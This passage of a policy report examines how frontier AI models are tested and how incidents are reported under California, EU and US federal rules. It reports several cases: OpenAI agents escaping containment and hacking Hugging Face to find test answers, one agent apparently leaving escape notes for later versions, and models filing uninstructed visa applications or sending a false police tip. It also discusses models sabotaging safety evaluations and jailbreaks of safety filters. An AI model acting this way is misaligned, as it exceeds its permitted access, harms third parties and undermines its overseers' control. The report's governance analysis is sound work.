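| Choosing the dangers | The law defines catastrophic risk; the developer picks the capabilities to test | The Code names four risks; the developer looks for others | The president chose advanced cyber capabilities |
| Building the test | Developer | Developer, under the Code's general standards | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, in classified form |
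| Running it | Developer, with outsiders if it wishes | Developer, usually with independent evaluators too; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | Federal agencies, by a process they have not made public |
| Setting the pass mark | Developer | Developer, in measurable terms | The NSA director decides which models are "covered"; no public standard for a safe release |
| Deciding on release | Developer | Developer; the Commission can later restrict or recall the model | Developer, on paper |
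| Telling the public or the state | Public summary by release day; a separate confidential summary on internal use | Full report to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Results go to developers "as appropriate"; no duty to tell the public |

California's legislature did part of the work in the top row by listing the kinds of catastrophe, such as weapons that kill on a large scale and models that evade their developer's control. After that, officials have no assigned role until the developer publishes its summary. The European AI Office can step in earlier. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, when the company's information is not enough to judge compliance. This is a reserve power, and the evidence normally comes from the company's own tests.

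A complete pass mark must define how dangerous a model may be before it needs safeguards and how good those safeguards must be. Alder's framework defined both, but the published part of the federal scheme defines only the first. Officials decide whether a model is powerful enough to deserve attention, but the order sets no standard for when it is safe enough to release.

### What a reader of a system card can check

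A system card is the technical report a developer publishes about a new model. California lets developers put the required release summary in the system card, so for most outsiders the card is the main evidence that testing took place.

Anthropic's system card and related documents for Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, disclose a lot, but outsiders can verify little of it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and reported a large jump in cyber capabilities before releasing the model. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of development, and put their average productivity gain at four times.

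A reader can check whether the documents cover the topics the company promised in its framework. If a benchmark is public and the model is on sale, an outside researcher can also rerun the test and compare scores. Outsiders could not do that for Mythos Preview while Anthropic kept it from general release. Even when a model is on sale, the researcher gets the version with safeguards, while the company may have tested one without them.

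The productivity figure is harder to check. A reader would need the individual answers from staff, and ideally a record of how much work they finished with and without the model, because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. A reader also can't tell how much effort testers put into elicitation, or whether they ran an experiment several times and reported the most favorable run. A company could omit these details without writing anything false.

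Outsiders with real access to a system find problems that they couldn't find by reading about it. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters and found "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past the filters on almost any topic. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. But each of these checks depended on the developer's invitation, as does most of the industry's growing paid outside auditing.

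### Executive Order 14409

The federal government has begun to take over some of the testing for one danger, cyberattacks. On June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things, in consultation with the Commerce Department and several White House officials.

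One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting others. Unlike the computing threshold in the state laws, the federal one depends on what a model can do, which is closer to the actual danger. But a developer that hasn't seen the classified benchmark can't know in advance whether its model will be covered.

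The other was a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. A developer can ask officials whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These are organizations that get early access so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. They are meant to include operators such as hospitals, banks and utilities, and the government helps choose them.

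The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. A company planning to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1 would give the government access from about August 2. Officials would have up to a month with the model before the banks received it, and could learn more in September, before the public release.

An earlier draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is enough to run a prepared set of benchmarks, but probably not enough to study how a new model behaves in unfamiliar systems, especially if several companies submit models at once.

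The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits. The section would give the NSA no power to stop the release of a model it found alarming. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that to create such a power lawfully, the administration would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order did not do, or get a new one from Congress.

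### How voluntary the track is

Events in the same month cast doubt on the word "voluntary." On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to remove them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

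The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats these steps together as a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank with no sympathy for the administration, but the timing supports part of its case. OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request just after the government took a competitor's models off the market, though we don't know whether it would have agreed anyway. The Center also allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, which is fair, since a model that is very good at hacking is dangerous.

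Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action arbitrary, noting that it apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak and did not rest on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Officials could not have applied the testing framework because it did not exist yet. But they could have explained what evidence persuaded them, and other developers would then have known what to avoid.

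The federal and state systems have opposite weaknesses. California makes developers publish their standards, with redactions, but lets them decide whether to release a model. Federal officials have shown that they can influence a release, but they have published no standard for judging whether they used that influence well.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework on time but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Industry representatives were due at the White House the next day to discuss it. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the public still had not seen the framework.

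In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued four federal offices on September 1, according to its article *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was redacted, apart from the names of two White House officials who took part in the discussions.

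The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. As of early December 2026, no public version appears to exist.

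There is a good argument for keeping the benchmarks secret. A published hacking test could teach attackers something, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But the government could publish the rules around the test without revealing the benchmark questions, including how long a review takes, who makes the decision, what kinds of organization can become trusted partners and how a company can challenge a result.

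Secrecy also favors the companies that took part in discussing the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Smaller developers may therefore have to plan launches around unpublished rules that their largest competitors have already read.

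### One agency on both sides of the test

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for repairing the federal track. Liu's main criticism is that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, the agency best placed to notice it is the one that built the benchmark, and no qualified outsider can see enough to correct it.

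Under the order, the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, and the NSA director must consult other officials before designating a model. But consultation inside the government is a weak check when the director makes the final decision and the evidence is classified.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. These centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they can't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

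The proposal would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, although Liu considers the delay manageable because the centers already do related work. Their dependence on government funding is a harder problem, since much of it comes from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The centers would be well insulated from OpenAI or Google, but less so from the NSA, whose benchmark they would be checking. They could still catch technical errors, which is what Liu mainly wants from them.

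The same criticism applies with more force to SB 53, since the NSA at least doesn't sell the models it judges.

### The federal testing center

The United States already had a civilian office for testing AI models, but the June order does not name it. That office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have since 2024 let the office test models before release, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same.

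The Commerce Department hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former government officials in reporting that officials at the center had been told to report informally to a White House office.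 The accounts differ, but both describe the White House taking more direct control.

Critics told the AP that political officials might soften or bury the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center's budget is only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's and 2 percent of the annual revenue that makes a company a large developer under the state laws.

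The AP also reported that the center had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. In August, members of Congress asked why. The center may still be doing good work in private, but a hospital can't use an unpublished assessment to decide whether to use a model, and a California official can't use one to judge whether a developer's own summary is believable. The AP compared this with car safety, where U.S. government researchers run crash tests themselves and publish the results.

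The administration has asked companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact announced in September, without explaining how it will monitor them. California's officials, who have no laboratory of their own, therefore can't count on regular, independent federal results to compare with developers' claims.

### Models that never leave the company

All of this testing is easiest to organize around a release, which has a date and a product that others can examine. But developers often use a model internally well before release. Suppose a company finishes training a powerful model in January, uses it to write code and design a successor, and sells only a smaller version in July. A duty triggered by public release would require the first document in July, six months after the company began using the powerful model, and that document would describe the smaller one.

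Internal models can also be riskier in some ways. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse harmful requests. These models may have permission to edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. But the users are employees the company knows and can watch, so misuse by strangers is less of a worry. The greater danger is that a model with access to the systems used to build the next model makes a serious mistake or pursues its own goal.

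Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how the law deals with such models. One, which they call scope ambiguity, is that a company can't always tell, or can dispute, whether a duty covers internal use. California's law explicitly covers internal use but applies some duties only when that use is "extensive", a word it doesn't define. If 40 researchers use a model every day, a company could reasonably argue either way. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built and used solely for scientific research. That exemption is hard to apply when the company's main business is AI research.

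Another gap is that models keep changing between scheduled checks. A company that retrains an internal model every week will go through about a dozen versions between quarterly summaries to California. The statute doesn't specify how large a change must be to require an earlier update. The EU Code requires a new assessment after a material change, but the company decides what is material.

The remaining problem is that officials have little information about models used only inside a company. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. An internal model gets none of this outside scrutiny, so officials mostly learn what the company tells them. New York will require large developers to register, so the state will know which companies exist but not what models they are running. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because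 a regulator needs information to know where to look but can compel a company to provide it only if the regulator is already looking.

These gaps affect the laws unequally. California still gets quarterly summaries. The EU gets a detailed model report when a company puts a model on the market, but for a purely internal model it relies mainly on the company's general framework. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and model weights, yet Kwon and Casper find that its penalties apply only when a company releases a system externally. The June executive order has a similar limit. Its 30-day period comes before a release to partners, so it never begins for a model that the company keeps for itself, although the company may request an assessment.

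### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that developers should answer about their internal models, to address the shortage of information. They count a model as internal if it does "privileged" work, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the company also sells it to the public. This is sensible because selling a model doesn't make its access to the company's training systems any safer.

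| Subject | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model relates to public ones; scores on benchmarks of AI research and software engineering; share of internal computing devoted to it |
| Use | Tasks it performs; how long it works without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | What monitors the model; whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors; results of tests for misaligned behavior |
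| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behavior and updates its rules |

Some of the answers could help a competitor or show an attacker which safeguards to evade. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish general summaries and give the sensitive details confidentially to regulators or trusted outside experts. Companies would report new benchmark scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first.

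The proposal fits easily into existing law. California already receives quarterly summaries, and the EU Code already calls for companies to explain how they use their models in development and oversight, though neither specifies the contents in as much detail. If five developers answered the same questions, a California official could compare their answers and ask why one company reviewed 90 percent of changes to its training process and another only 20 percent.

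Companies would still be reporting on themselves, and some of their answers would be less informative than they appear. For example, "reviewed by a human expert" could describe a day of careful work or a quick glance. The benchmarks may also stop being informative, because the best models are approaching the maximum score on some of them. The proposal would give officials better questions to ask, but they would still need access and skilled staff to check the answers.

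### When models do the safety work

The questions about human review matter more because models now do part of developers' safety work. Charnock and colleagues list model evaluations and safety research among the tasks companies give to internal models. They warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate this research, insert vulnerabilities into code or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

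Manipulation of this kind would undermine the assumption that the people who sign a company's test results know how well their staff and tools did the work. Alder might ask a model to write 1,000 harmful requests for testing its safeguards, and the model might secretly write easy ones. If the safeguards blocked 995 of them, Alder would meet its 99 percent target and publish the result in good faith. But if the safeguards would have blocked only 970 of a more carefully written set, the public would have been misled although nobody at Alder lied. Alder might not even have broken the law, because California has a good-faith exception for false statements.

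An outside auditor who compared Alder's summary with its records would find that they matched. To discover the error, someone would have to examine the requests, or compare the scores with those from a second set written by a person or an unrelated model. None of the three state laws requires either check.

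## How incidents are reported to governments

If a developer's tests miss a danger, officials will probably learn about it only after something has gone wrong. The three state laws and the EU's AI Act therefore require developers to report certain incidents. Officials receive a report only if the company notices the incident, decides it meets the legal definition and sends in the details. In the best-documented case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

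### How the hack came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to public products. It meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents got out, reached the internet and, without being told to attack Hugging Face, entered its systems to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 agent actions from July 9 to 13 (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to any software it shipped.

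Hugging Face's staff caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The company published a notice on July 16 and told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

It is unclear when OpenAI learned of the incident. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI knew nothing until it read Hugging Face's notice. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff searched their own records after reading the notice. The date matters because California counts its reporting deadline from discovery, and a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

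According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organization GovAI, the public has learned of similar incidents from independent researchers, the companies involved and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already required incident reporting by then, which suggests that their systems were missing the events they most needed to catch.

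### What the laws define as an incident

California's definition of an incident has four parts, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in its analysis of SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition but set a shorter deadline, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA. In October 2026 three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, added a voluntary definition that does not depend on harm.

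| Rules | What counts | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control causing death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
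| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; for companies that signed the Code of Practice, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
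| Federal guidance | An agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls; near misses as a separate category | Voluntary, although a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately |

Two of California's incident categories require an injury, but one as minor as a broken arm would be enough. The catastrophic-risk category has a far higher threshold, because the harm must come from an event as large as the law's definition of a catastrophe requires.

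### Whether the Hugging Face hack qualified

| Test | Did the hack meet it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| California: access to model weights | No | Nobody was injured |
| California: catastrophic risk | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed causes, but there is no sign of losses near the threshold | Amount of injury or damage |
| California: loss of control | No. The agents escaped, but hurt nobody | Injury |
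| California: deception of the developer | Arguable | Whether the escape involved deception, and whether the test was meant to provoke it |
| New York and Illinois | Same answers, had the laws been in force | Same |
| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not | Injury, infrastructure, rights or property |
| EU, with the Commission's guidelines | Probably | Whether a hack by a model is a breach "related to the model" |
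| Federal guidance, had it existed | Yes | Whether anyone instructed the agents to do it; harm is irrelevant |

The deception category is the only part of California's definition that doesn't require actual harm, so it is the best argument that OpenAI had to report. The agents defeated OpenAI's controls, but breaking through a barrier isn't obviously deception. Reuters' sources said that one agent left notes for later versions, which may have included advice on escaping from contained environments. The notes would help to show deception if the agent had also tried to hide them from OpenAI's staff.

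The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not escape, so the exclusion may not apply. An official would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the hack "an unprecedented cyber incident", which would make the higher risk harder to deny.

California officials took the narrower view and said the hack fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the law's author, told Pho that the state should have adopted his earlier, stronger bill. By contrast, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a summary of a bill to amend the law, states that it is unclear whether any incident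 of the past year qualified. Fischer and Presta likewise find that no incident has clearly met the threshold.

The state's reading is easy to defend on the three categories that require harm. Deception is a closer question, and another official could reasonably have decided it the other way. But a reporting law shouldn't need a strained argument about deception to cover an event this serious. The definition makes the duty to report depend on where the agents happened to go. If the same agents had entered a hospital's network and a patient had been injured because treatment was delayed, the loss-of-control category would have covered the event, although OpenAI's mistake would have been the same.

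### How Europe handled the hack

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack, but lawyers disagree on whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover a hack that causes no physical injury or serious damage, and that the Commission's guidelines, which do cover cybersecurity breaches, aren't binding. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this hack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

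A LawAI article of the same title quotes the guidelines as covering "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That phrase most naturally describes an attack on a model, such as the theft of its weights. It fits an attack by a model on someone else less well, though OpenAI's agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. The guidelines matter in practice because only the Commission enforces these rules, and a company that ignored the guidelines would risk losing in court.

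After OpenAI notified the AI Office, the Office judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as the first test of the rules. The Office had gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, after the hack. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests for information to August 24.

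In another case, known as the RubyGems incident, OpenAI sent no formal report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the event and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The EU definition may be broader than California's, but in both places the company is the first to decide whether an event is serious enough to report.

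### OpenAI's proposed definition

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI's later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, cites the hack as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards.

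OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face incident without proof of injury, and the word "could" might extend it to some failed attempts, but it would still leave out other failures of control. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats this as a good example of what the federal guidance calls a "control incident", because the model did something nobody had told it to do. OpenAI's definition would probably exclude the case, because the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

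The federal definition covers more of what a regulator would want to know, including failures that stay inside the company. It leaves out cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because the guidance treats those as a different kind of problem. But developers can ignore the definition. The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. Fischer and Presta find no current federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts.

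### When the deadline starts

The date a reporting deadline runs from can matter as much as its length. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on July 16, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 19, the EU Code's five-day deadline on July 21, and California's 15-day deadline on July 31. If it learned only on July 20, when the two companies reportedly made official contact, each deadline would have expired four days later. OpenAI's public announcement on July 21 would therefore have come after the 72-hour deadline if the clock started on July 16, but before it if the clock started on July 20.

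California's law gives a company 15 days to report an incident after detecting it, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has longer to report. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the department criticized the delay. Even if the law had covered the event, a report in early October would have been on time, more than two months after the tip.

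A regulator could challenge weak monitoring under the incident section of a developer's safety framework, but the company writes that section. A law could instead set minimum standards for monitoring, or add a second deadline that starts when the incident occurs. That deadline would be harsh on a company that had looked carefully and found nothing, so it would need an exception for reasonable efforts.

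Reports filed under short deadlines are often incomplete or wrong, but companies that wait until they are certain can report too late. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. California's law sensibly lets a company amend its report when it learns more.

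### What California receives and publishes

A critical safety incident report to the Office of Emergency Services must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the federal guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct the agents' actions, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. A California official reading a report on a hack that included only the required information would know that the hack had happened but might not know why, or whether the company had fixed the problem.

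Having to explain why an incident qualifies also makes borderline reports awkward. A company unsure whether an incident fits the deception category would have to argue in writing that its own model deceived it and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. A box marked "may qualify" would make it easier to report first and settle the legal question later.

Members of the public can use the same channel, so Hugging Face could have submitted its own report even before it knew which company's agents were responsible. The law requires the Office to review reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public, so it would have no duty to read a victim's report even if the victim noticed the incident first.

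The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request. The Office and the attorney general may share them within government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The law doesn't require the Office to investigate the cause, order a repair or warn other developers who might have the same weakness. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. The state must decide, for example, which reports need a response the same night and which can wait for the yearly summary.

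From January 1, 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The public will see only this summary. Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how to submit an incident report but doesn't list how many have arrived. No public count appears to exist, so outsiders can't tell whether the office has received any reports.

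The first summary may not be very informative. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed description of a single incident could identify the company, so the Office may publish little more than a total. A low total would be hard to interpret because it could result from safe models, weak monitoring, a narrow definition of an incident, or companies not reporting incidents.

### Why companies may keep quiet

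The more useful an incident report is, the more legal risk it creates for the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. That information could help other developers avoid the same mistake, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it to build a case. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still seek the company's own copy in a lawsuit.

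Concern for reputation can also discourage reporting. If one developer reports every near miss and its competitors report none, the careful company can look reckless by comparison and may lose customers to companies that looked less hard for incidents.

Because the definition is unclear, a company can present either worry as a legal reason not to report. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, finds that an agent has left its test environment and read another company's files. Alder's lawyers can truthfully advise that nobody was hurt and that the deception category probably doesn't apply. Staying silent is then cheaper than reporting and legally defensible, especially if nobody else is likely to find out.

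Governments can take years to settle which incidents companies must report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the term "critical safety incident" with the language of a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report under it.

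We don't know how common under-reporting is, because nobody can count the unreported cases. But companies have disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face hack and let outside researchers investigate the agents' behavior, which is more than SB 53 would have required.

Voluntary disclosure lets the company decide when to disclose an incident and which details to include. OpenAI spoke publicly after the victim had already announced the attack. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. These cases are consistent with companies disclosing readily once a story is likely to come out anyway, but we can learn little from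 them about incidents that no outsider witnessed.

### Broader definitions and confidential channels

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) had already found that public databases missed such events. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports at the time but covered only tangible harm from deployed systems.

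California now seems likely to consider a wider definition. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that included expanded incident reporting. Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, introduced on December 7, would cover the recent loss-of-control incidents, shorten the deadlines, and lower the catastrophic-risk threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so the lower threshold alone would not have covered it, and the separate change on loss of control matters more for similar cases.

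A definition can also be too broad. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and an agent crosses a minor boundary in one of every 100,000, counting each as a near miss would mean filing 10 reports a day, or 3,650 a year. A small office would soon stop reading them. A sensible system would probably require immediate individual reports of serious escapes and periodic summaries of minor ones. Officials could then look for patterns in the summaries, such as the same safeguard failing at several companies.

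Confidential or anonymous reports would reduce the damage to a company's reputation. The summary of Kolt's paper by IAPS, a research institute, suggests removing a developer's identity from some potentially damaging information. Removing the name works better for common types of failure than for famous incidents. Anyone who read the news in July, for example, could identify the developer in a report about agents entering a model-hosting site. The agency also needs the company's name to ask follow-up questions and check that the company fixed the problem.

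To make reports easier to verify, GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data and make agents easier to trace to their operators, and it wants independent investigations of the most serious events. Better tracing might have let Hugging Face learn whom to call several days sooner. Investigators could check a company's account against the preserved records, which they can't do with only a short and plain statement.

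### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a company from some consequences of what it reports. GovAI suggests piloting one to encourage early, candid reports. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting companies from liability arising from reporting, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

A rule that protects companies that report incidents can cover only the report or also the conduct it describes. If it covers only the report, a plaintiff can't use that document in court but can still prove negligence with emails, records and witnesses. Protecting the conduct as well could let a company supervise an agent badly, cause serious damage and avoid liability by reporting on time. The narrower rule is easier to justify, though it gives a company worried about lawsuits less reason to report.

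American pilots and other aviation staff can report unsafe events to a confidential program run by NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection excludes accidents and crimes. An AI version could cover near misses and promptly reported minor breaches, but exclude deliberate concealment and serious injury. It would work best if one body received the reports and another imposed fines.

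### What happened when plants reported their own violations

The most relevant evidence comes from environmental law. Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived the punitive part of fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) examined whether plants that used this policy were actually policing themselves or only seeking lower fines.

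Toffel and Short compared American plants that had voluntarily disclosed violations with similar plants that had not, and followed both groups over time. After the disclosures, regulators inspected the disclosing plants less often than the comparison group. The disclosing plants also complied better with the law and had fewer abnormal events that released toxic chemicals, so regulators seem to have been right, on average, to trust them a little more.

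The result on toxic releases is especially useful because fewer inspections would not directly reduce releases, though they would reduce the number of violations found even if nothing had changed at the plant. The measure is imperfect because plants report these releases themselves.

The main uncertainty arises because the plants chose to disclose. A plant might hire a better environmental manager, who then reports old violations and repairs the equipment. The new manager would have caused both the disclosure and the improvement. Comparing similar plants removes differences that researchers can see, such as size, industry and past violations, but not a change in management's attitude that the data don't capture. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a voluntary report is a good sign than that reporting makes a plant safer. It is even weaker evidence about plants that report only because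 the law forces them to.

*Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that plants were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Safe harbors can therefore encourage reports, and so can a believable threat that an inspector will find the problem first. California's AI law currently provides neither a safe harbor for companies nor routine inspections.

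For AI, this research mainly weakens the objection that lenient treatment will attract only companies with something to hide. It can't show how much a safe harbor would affect a handful of frontier developers, because the environmental agency dealt with thousands of plants, fairly clear rules and violations that an inspector could confirm.

AI lawmakers would also need to consider the environmental policy's condition that a company generally gets no reduction if it discloses a violation only after regulators or outsiders have found it or were about to. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably get no credit for its July announcement if, as Reuters' sources said, it learned about the hack from the victim.

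## Compliance staff, whistleblowers and cloud providers as private police

The reporting and testing laws impose duties on "a developer", but a company complies only if particular employees do the work. When Alder, the imaginary company with the strict framework, promises to block 99 percent of harmful requests, an engineer has to build the filter, someone has to judge whether the test was hard enough, and an executive has to hold back the product if the filter fails. The state laws specify very little about who these people should be or how much power they should have.

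### Layers of control inside a company

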